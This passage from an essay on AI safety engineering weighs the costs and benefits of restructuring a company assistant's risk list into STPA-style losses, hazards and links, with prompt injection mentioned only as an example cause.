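The rewrite replaces ten short names with five losses, six hazards and 13 links, all of which somebody has to maintain. For example, the company has to review every hazard again if it gives the assistant access to calendars. Calendars can contain medical appointments, so H1 would need new causes and perhaps new safeguards.

The work also takes several kinds of expertise. A security engineer may know how hidden instructions get into an email but not who is legally entitled to an employee's records. Assigning types can also lead to long arguments, especially over borderline cases such as permissions. If people agree on the boundary but still disagree on a type, they can pick one, record the reason and move on, as long as the links are correct. Leveson and Thomas treat the hazard list as provisional anyway, since later steps of the analysis may uncover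 new hazards.

Old names are worth keeping as search terms. "Hallucination" and "data breach" will appear in past incident reports and customers' questionnaires. If the company deletes those names, it may lose the link between a hazard and the company's record of what has gone wrong.

A much easier option than a full rewrite is to keep the old list and add two columns, one for each entry's type and one for what it leads to. For prompt injection, the columns would read "cause" and "the assistant discloses personal data or acts without authority". The type column quickly shows whether the list has any hazards at all. This method works less well for causes with many effects, because the second column soon becomes crowded.

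Some lists don't need even that. People in a brainstorming session should be free to write down "bioweapon attack" without stopping to classify it. A security team's checklist of attacks already contains only one type of entry, so it needs only an accurate title. A company whose chatbot writes birthday poems and has no access to tools or personal data may have so few hazards that everyone can keep the distinctions in mind.

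The rewrite is worthwhile if the company uses the entries as more than reminders. To derive requirements from them, compare their frequencies, merge them with another organisation's list or cite them in a safety case, it needs to know which entries are hazards and what each entry is linked to. The original ten names can still serve as a checklist for the next review, under a heading such as "Topics to consider".
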